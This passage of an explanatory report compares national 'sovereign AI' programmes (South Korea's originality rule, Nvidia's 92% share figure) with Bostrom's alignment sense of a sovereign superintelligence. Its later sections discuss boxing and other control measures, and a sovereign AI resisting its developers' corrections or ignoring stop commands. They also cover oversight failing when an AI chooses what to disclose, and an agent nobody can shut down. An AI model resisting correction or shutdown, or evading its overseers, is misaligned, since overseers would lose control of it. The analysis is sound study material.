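| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | None; trained from scratch | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s on the public Alps supercomputer | Open, with training code and details of the data | Better than Llama 3.3 70B at translating German into Romansh |

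These results suggest that local data can help a mid-sized model outperform general open models of similar or larger size. They include no comparison between any of the four and the closed systems that lead in late 2026. AI Singapore and the Technology Innovation Institute also chose the tests on which they reported success, although a test of Arabic or Burmese is surely more useful to their users than another test in English.

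Apertus gives its owners the most control. Public institutions trained it on a public machine, and outsiders can examine how they did it. Yet Einstein (2026), in *Middle East Leads Sovereign AI LLM Race in H1 2026*, ranked Falcon H1 first on a sovereignty index by the market research firm Counterpoint. The index also counts language and practical use, so it measures more than independence.

SEA-LION, by contrast, came to rely on foreign models. AI Singapore trained the first version, a small model, from scratch. Later versions started from Llama, then Google's Gemma and, in late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore now knows less about what is in the model, but it got a much stronger starting point for little money. It could also change supplier within months, which no country has managed with chips.

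Mistral shows the limits of a European alternative. Six national projects, including Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT, were built wholly or partly on its models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay drawing on the CNAS index, found no such project newer than February 2025, even though European governments talked about sovereignty more than ever in the following year.

### South Korea's from-scratch rule

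South Korea tried to set rules for what counts as a national model, partly for political reasons. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 spurred Korean efforts to build models at home by describing the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts Seoul's position.

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It offered them chips, data and money, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Regular evaluations were to reduce the field to two. The teams had to design and train their own models, and could not submit a foreign model they had trained further. The ministry later explained that a team could use published designs but, at minimum, had to train its own weights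 from scratch.

The dispute began around New Year 2026, when Ko Suk-hyun, the head of a rival startup, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Ko had compared the weights of the two models' normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and found a cosine similarity of about 97%. Cosine similarity is 100% when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other.

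That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because developers usually set these weights to 1 before training and they tend to stay positive. Two unrelated lists of numbers that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 96%. Upstage showed its training records at a public session and found similar scores against other, unrelated models, and Ko apologised.

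The case against Naver was stronger. Its model interpreted images with a vision encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. Naver had taken the encoder and its trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged this but argued that the encoder was a standard part it could replace and that the core of the model was its own. Critics also noticed that SK Telecom's code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's, but SK Telecom had trained the weights itself.

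On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver and NC AI. Naver had scored high enough to advance but failed the originality requirement, while NC AI's scores were too low. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and in February the ministry filled a vacant place with Motif, a startup belonging to the AI company Moreh.

The ministry's distinction between designs and weights is sensible, since AI researchers everywhere reuse published designs, and a team learns to build its next model by training weights from scratch. It is less clear whether Naver should have been eliminated for one borrowed encoder. A Korean ministry using Naver's model would have lost nothing if Alibaba had later closed Qwen, because Naver already had its copy. But if the programme aimed to develop Korean skill in every part of a model, the borrowed encoder was a gap.

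The rule also applied only to models, not to the chips used to train them. CNAS records that SK Telecom trained its 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s over about 73 days. 박 (2026) notes in *"세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속"…한국은 예외?*, a Korean news report, that Moreh, which belongs to the same family of companies as Motif, had built an earlier 102-billion-parameter model on AMD chips instead of Nvidia's. But that model started from an American one, Llama 3, as its name, Llama-3-Motif-102B, shows.

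### What the 92% figure counts

That report appeared amid many headlines about Nvidia's hold on the field. Benzinga's *Nvidia's Next AI Gold Rush Is Here* (2026) told investors that Nvidia already controlled 92% of the coming boom in national AI spending. The figure comes from Counterpoint, which announced it on 5 August 2026 in Einstein's *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index*. The firm looked at more than 80 countries, excluding the United States and China, and found more than 170 domestic language models in 55 of them. It put Nvidia's share at 92.4%, AMD's at 4.1%, and that of Cerebras, an American chip company with close ties to the UAE, at 1.7%.

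Accounts differ on how developers used Nvidia's chips for these models. 박 writes that developers trained or ran them on Nvidia hardware. The Japanese analysis *ソブリンAIにおけるNVIDIAの92％シェア分析と各国の独自LLM基盤整備に向けた選択肢* (林, 2026) mentions only training. Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) says it will show whose chips the models "are actually trained on", which favours the training-only account.

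The percentages appear to be shares of a total of 172 models. Counts of 159 for Nvidia, seven for AMD, three for Cerebras and three for others would match all the published figures. 林 names three models in the last group: Japan's Fugaku-LLM, which was trained on Fujitsu processors, Israel's Jamba 2, which AI21 Labs trained on Google's chips, and Sakana AI's EvoLLM-JP. Sakana made EvoLLM-JP by merging existing models, which took very little computing. Those models descend from Mistral 7B, so EvoLLM-JP also depended indirectly on Nvidia's chips.

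If this reading is right, a small adaptation of Llama counts as much as A.X K1, and the 92% is not a share of chips, spending or computing power. It is also weak evidence about the machines that run the models for the public, for which buyers have more alternatives. The Korean chipmaker Rebellions, for instance, is working with SK Telecom on chips for running models.

CNAS puts the share of infrastructure projects with Nvidia chips much lower, at 45%. The two figures are compatible because CNAS counts data centres and computing programmes, and many entries in its index do not specify a chip supplier, so 45% is a minimum. Nvidia dominates the training of national models on either count, but neither figure supports the claim that it controls 92% of sovereign AI.

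### Oil concessions and managed interdependence

Yew and colleagues object to selling sovereignty at all. They argue that a company offering a "sovereign" cloud or AI factory turns a contested political value into a product and gets to define that value by what it sells. They borrow four meanings of sovereignty from the political scientist Stephen Krasner: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside powers, and recognition by other states. A data centre that keeps records in the country helps control what crosses the border, but it may do nothing to free the country from outside powers if a foreign company can still decide on its updates, prices and replacement parts.

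Yew and colleagues worry that buyers of sovereign AI will end up in a similar position to Middle Eastern oil states before nationalisation. Under concession agreements, foreign companies obtained exclusive rights over oil-bearing land, and the host state had limited authority over an industry on its own territory. The researchers recommend that governments measure how much technology passes to them and trace their data as a resource.

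They concede one large difference, which is that the oil companies came for something the host country had, whereas AI companies are offering to supply what it lacks. This weakens the buyer's bargaining position. A seized oil field can produce for decades, but a state that seizes an AI factory gets chips that are already ageing and no right to the next generation.

The history of nationalisation also supports a clean break less than one might expect. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, but Britain withdrew its technicians and organised a boycott, exports collapsed, and a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister in 1953. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from its American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980, while keeping their expertise and customers. By then the company had trained Saudi engineers for decades. The Saudi approach worked, though it was slow and the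 country remained heavily dependent on foreign companies.

The control these programmes give resembles what Singh and Sengupta call "managed interdependence". They point out that even the leaders depend on other countries, the United States for critical minerals and China for American semiconductor technology. They argue that a government should keep control of what matters most, such as sensitive data and model testing, and accept foreign suppliers elsewhere. Meinhardt and colleagues take a similar view and add that many vendor projects give local developers their first real access to AI chips.

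This answers anyone who wants complete self-sufficiency, but Yew and colleagues object only to the terms of dependence, and a vendor can call almost any terms interdependence. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a more demanding standard, which is that a country or group of countries should have enough computing power of its own to make its dependence reversible.

Singapore meets that standard for models, because it has replaced its base model more than once and keeps a working copy of each. Britain meets part of it. Bristol's machine would keep running through a dispute with a cloud company, and two public sites with different chip suppliers at least keep British engineers familiar with more than Nvidia's software. India can move work between operators, but Singh and Sengupta warn that it lacks a coordinated way to govern how models change after release. Canada's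 award to Cohere looks more like what the critics describe, because the public paid for access to an American company's data centre and will have to pay again when the contract ends.

South Korea's teams now know how to train very large models, a benefit that the other tests miss. This is the technology transfer that Yew and colleagues want governments to measure. The trade-off was a rule that caused the competition to lose one of its strongest entrants.

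Domestic compute can also increase carbon emissions. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 chips would emit 13,795 tons of carbon dioxide a year on India's electricity grid and 412 tons on Sweden's. A country may do better to rent compute in Sweden for work that involves no sensitive data and could be moved home in a crisis.

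## How does the phrase clash with Bostrom's "sovereign" in alignment writing?

In the programmes described so far, the sovereign is a country and the AI is something it owns, rents or subsidises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the alignment sense of the word in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, where he compared four types, or "castes", of superintelligence, by which he meant AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

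### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world in pursuit of "broad and possibly very long-range" objectives. A tool, like a spreadsheet, does not pursue goals.

For example, an oracle could explain how to make a malaria vaccine, but people would have to make it. A genie could make the vaccine on command and then stop. A sovereign with the goal of improving human health might work on malaria without being told to, then move on to other diseases.

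Bostrom thought the first three types could ultimately achieve much the same things. An oracle could supply step-by-step instructions for anything a genie would do, or the source code for a genie. The three types differ mainly in which safety precautions work. Developers can "box" an oracle by cutting it off from everything except a narrow channel for questions and answers. They can also give it "domestic" goals, which limit its effect on the world, for example by allowing it only a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps. Boxing works less well for a genie, which has to act, and not at all for a sovereign. Domestic goals hardly suit a system with a broad mandate to change things. A sovereign's developers therefore have to rely on giving it the right goals, and they may get only one attempt.

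On these grounds a sovereign looks like the most dangerous of the three, but Bostrom also saw advantages in it. An oracle or a genie gives enormous power to whoever controls it, and that person may be foolish or corrupt. Developers could instead build a sovereign that gives no person or group special influence and resists later attempts to change its purpose. They could even give it an abstract goal, such as doing whatever is fairest, without knowing what this would involve. Rival groups might accept such a goal more readily, because none of them could tell who would gain from it. Bostrom also pointed out that people do not want obedience or domesticity for their own sake, so an AI with those goals would start with slightly different goals from its makers.

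The argument about corrupt operators works only if the developers get the goals right. A sovereign that resists a dictator's changes would also resist its developers' attempt to fix a mistake. Bostrom did not settle how the types rank on safety. He suspected that a genie combines many of the disadvantages of the other two, and that a tool powerful enough to be useful might start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

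### The thin line between a genie and a sovereign

Bostrom called the obvious advantage of a genie, that its user can tell it to stop, "largely illusory". The command to stop works if the genie has gone wrong in some mild way, but the genie will ignore it if carrying out the previous command has become its final goal.

The difference also shrinks as the genie gets better. A good genie follows the intention behind a command, and a superintelligent one could predict the command before anyone gave it. A sovereign could have the goal of doing whatever people would have asked of a genie, and could check with them when unsure. Either could show people the likely results in advance and ask for their approval.

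Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), written for an online reading group on the book, gives a reason to doubt that such oversight would help much. The future is too complicated for an AI to describe in full, so it has to choose what to mention. It can point out features of its plan that it knows might upset people, but if it is wrong about their values, it does not know that there is anything to point out.

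Grace rated the types by how far an AI acts on a set of preferences and how much say people still have in what it does. A sovereign scores high on the first and low on the second, which makes the category very broad. She noted that an AI that works at an office and does not take over the world "would also be a sovereign AI", as would her reader, "if you were artificial". A participant in the discussion suggested self-driving cars and automated trading systems as existing examples.

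Bostrom's definition is narrower than this. He was writing about superintelligence and required a sovereign to have broad objectives, which an AI that only processes invoices lacks. Grace's summary leaves out the word "broad" and the open-ended mandate, and keeps only autonomous action and potentially long-range objectives. Her version is still useful because it shows how sovereigns might arise through ordinary business decisions. She argued that a daily check on an AI's work is a small burden, but that an AI would be slow if a person had to understand its every decision, and less supervised competitors might drive it out.

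### "Sovereign AI" before and after Nvidia's campaign

Grace used the exact phrase in December 2014, almost nine years before Huang began using it. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, also has a topic page called "Sovereign AI" that defines the term in nearly the same words as Grace's summary. The page's edit history includes a reference to pages 148–150 of Bostrom's book. The edits are undated, so Grace's note is stronger evidence that this usage came before Huang's.

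*Potential alignment targets for a sovereign superintelligent AI* appeared on the alignment forum LessWrong on 3 October 2023, about a month before Huang's Paris speech. The post was meant to collect possible goals for such an AI, assuming researchers already knew how to instil them. One reply proposed that the AI should set up a process through which humans could decide the future, then hand power over to it. Another proposed corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction and to be switched off, which would make the AI a sovereign only as long as its operators did not object.

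The older sense stayed in use after the newer one spread. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Chi (2024) define "Sovereign AI" as a clever and powerful AI that acts autonomously in the world. They contrast it with tools and with an AI that follows human orders to shut down competing projects. They worry that someone might succeed in giving a sovereign its intended goal and only then discover that the goal was bad.

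Their main example is a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. In this version, simulated delegates negotiate on behalf of everyone. Cederborg and Chi write that the negotiating rules give the greatest advantage to people who most want to hurt others for its own sake, and that this went unnoticed for years. Bostrom had devised the rules for one person weighing several ethical theories. They did little harm there because ethical theories rarely require other theories to suffer, but in a population of billions, some people do want others to suffer.

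*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) applies "sovereign" to much smaller systems. It uses the word for an AI agent that runs on a blockchain, a ledger kept by thousands of independent computers, and holds its own cryptographic keys inside sealed hardware. Even the person who deployed the agent cannot inspect it or sign in its place. Its goal may be as narrow as making money by trading, so it might not meet Bostrom's definition. Hu and Fangting call it sovereign because nobody can stop it. That includes states, so a government seeking "sovereign AI" in the policy sense would be unlikely to want such an agent.

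In *Non-Sovereign AI for Open Human Domains*, Satooka argues that AI should be "non-sovereign" to avoid "sovereignty drift", in which people rely so heavily on a useful assistant that it ends up making decisions they only formally control. The self-published position paper was drafted with help from several AI models and offers no experiments. The two vocabularies are so far apart that an official working on a national programme might easily take "non-sovereign AI" in the title to mean a model rented from a foreign company.

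### Who is sovereign?

In policy writing, "sovereign AI" means AI that a sovereign state owns or at least controls, whereas in Bostrom's sense the AI itself is the sovereign. The phrase can be read either way because English uses "sovereign" both for things that belong to a sovereign state, as in "sovereign wealth fund", and for those who answer to no higher authority, as in "sovereign ruler".

Nvidia's explainer of 28 February 2024, as quoted in DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024), defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to produce AI with its own "infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". The definition doesn't cover how independently the AI acts, which is what Bostrom's term describes, regardless of who owns the system. An AI system can therefore be sovereign in both senses, in only one or in neither.

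| System | Sovereign AI in the policy sense? | A sovereign in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned chatbot | Yes, if the state also controls the compute, model and data | No |
| Private autonomous superintelligence | No | Yes |
| State-owned autonomous superintelligence | Yes, at least on paper | Yes |
| Private chatbot | Usually not | No |

With domestic chips, a national model and a local operator, the health ministry's chatbot described at the beginning would be as sovereign as policy could make it, but it would still only answer patients' questions. Bostrom's closest category is an oracle, though he reserved that word for systems with general superintelligence. A private chatbot run by a foreign company is not sovereign in either Nvidia's sense or Bostrom's. One owned by a domestic startup is a borderline case in Nvidia's sense, because programmes such as Britain's Sovereign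 AI Fund support private companies and count this as building national capability.

A private superintelligence acting on its own mandate is a sovereign in Bostrom's sense. Having its data centre in a country would not by itself make it sovereign AI in the policy sense, and that country's government might have less say over its own affairs than before.

A state-owned superintelligence is the hardest case because it fits both definitions, which then conflict. Bostrom expected that an operator could not hijack a sovereign once it was running, so a government could own the building, the chips and the weights and still be unable to change the AI's plans. Its programme would look like a complete success by the usual measures of ownership, but it would have almost no AI sovereignty. The government could try to avoid this by giving the AI the goal of carrying out official wishes, but such a system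 would be very close to a genie. A state that wants to stay in charge needs an oracle or a genie, the types Bostrom feared would give their controllers too much power.

Cederborg and Chi describe how governments might end up with a sovereign anyway. In their scenario, a coalition of normally adversarial states controls an early AI strong enough to stop all competing projects. The coalition in principle has unlimited time to decide what to do next, but one member may face an election, or the coalition may be about to collapse. Its leaders may then prefer to launch a sovereign with the best goal available rather than lose control of the decision. Cederborg and Chi call this a "Sovereign AI project", a phrase that would make a reader who knew only Nvidia's definition think of a data centre.

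### "Every country needs sovereign AI"

ICTworks' *Sovereign AI Is a Nvidia Sales Channel Using Development Language* quotes Huang as saying this to 4,000 delegates in Dubai. In the policy sense of "sovereign AI", the sentence describes ordinary industrial policy, whatever one thinks of the cost or Nvidia's motives.

In Bostrom's sense, giving every country a sovereign AI would mean creating nearly 200 superintelligences, each acting on its own open-ended mandate. He did consider a world with several superintelligences. If they had comparable power, each might have to respect the others, as a company obeys the law to avoid sanctions. This is one of the few outside restraints he thought might work on a sovereign. But he expected this balance to be hard to arrange unless AI developed slowly or the competing projects advanced together, and it would fail as soon as one AI gained a decisive lead.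 Even a stable balance would leave each AI free to use its share of power for whatever goal it had.

By Grace's wider definition the sentence becomes almost harmless again, since a few office programs that work without supervision would satisfy it.

### Documented mix-ups

The clearest confusion is in an article by the technology site Geeky Gadgets about Nvidia's pitch to governments. It opens with the national meaning, the development of AI "using a country's own resources". But under the heading "What is Sovereign AI?", it defines the term as AI systems that operate with a high degree of autonomy and without direct human intervention. It then discusses whether people could halt such systems, who would be responsible for the harm they did, and the danger of an arms race in autonomous weapons, before returning to data centres in France, Italy and India without acknowledging the change of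 meaning. The article does not mention Bostrom, and its author may have guessed the meaning from the word "sovereign".

Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) may make the opposite mistake. Its outline of Bostrom's argument illustrates his four types of AI with modern examples and gives "digital government" as the example of a sovereign. That phrase normally refers to online public services, such as filing a tax return, and in that sense the example would misread Bostrom. It could also mean government by an AI, which is much closer to what he had in mind. The outline is too brief to show which meaning was intended.

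Policy writers sometimes describe the AI itself as sovereign, as in Bostrom's older usage, without intending his meaning. Singh and Sengupta ask what it means "for AI to be sovereign", as if the AI would hold the sovereignty. They answer with their four pillars of national control, so anyone who reads on is unlikely to misunderstand them.

Researchers have criticised the term "AI sovereignty" for its ambiguity, which is a separate problem from its clash with Bostrom's "sovereign". Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* warns that people use the term for very different and often incompatible ideas, and that even governments seeking more say over domestic AI do not mean the same thing by it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, based on a workshop in June 2026, calls the concept "politically potent but analytically ambiguous" and traces its appeal mainly to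 a wish to manage dependence on others. These disputes are about what a state should control, and would remain even if alignment researchers had chosen another word.

The term is clearly ambiguous between the policy sense and Bostrom's, but this has not been shown to cause practical harm. A confused article on a gadget site is poor evidence that a minister has misread a safety paper or that a regulator has written the wrong rule. Context usually makes the meaning clear, because the policy literature is mostly about chips and data centres, while the alignment literature is mostly about the goals of machines that do not yet exist. Misunderstanding is more likely where the two subjects overlap, as in Cederborg and Chi's coalition of governments.
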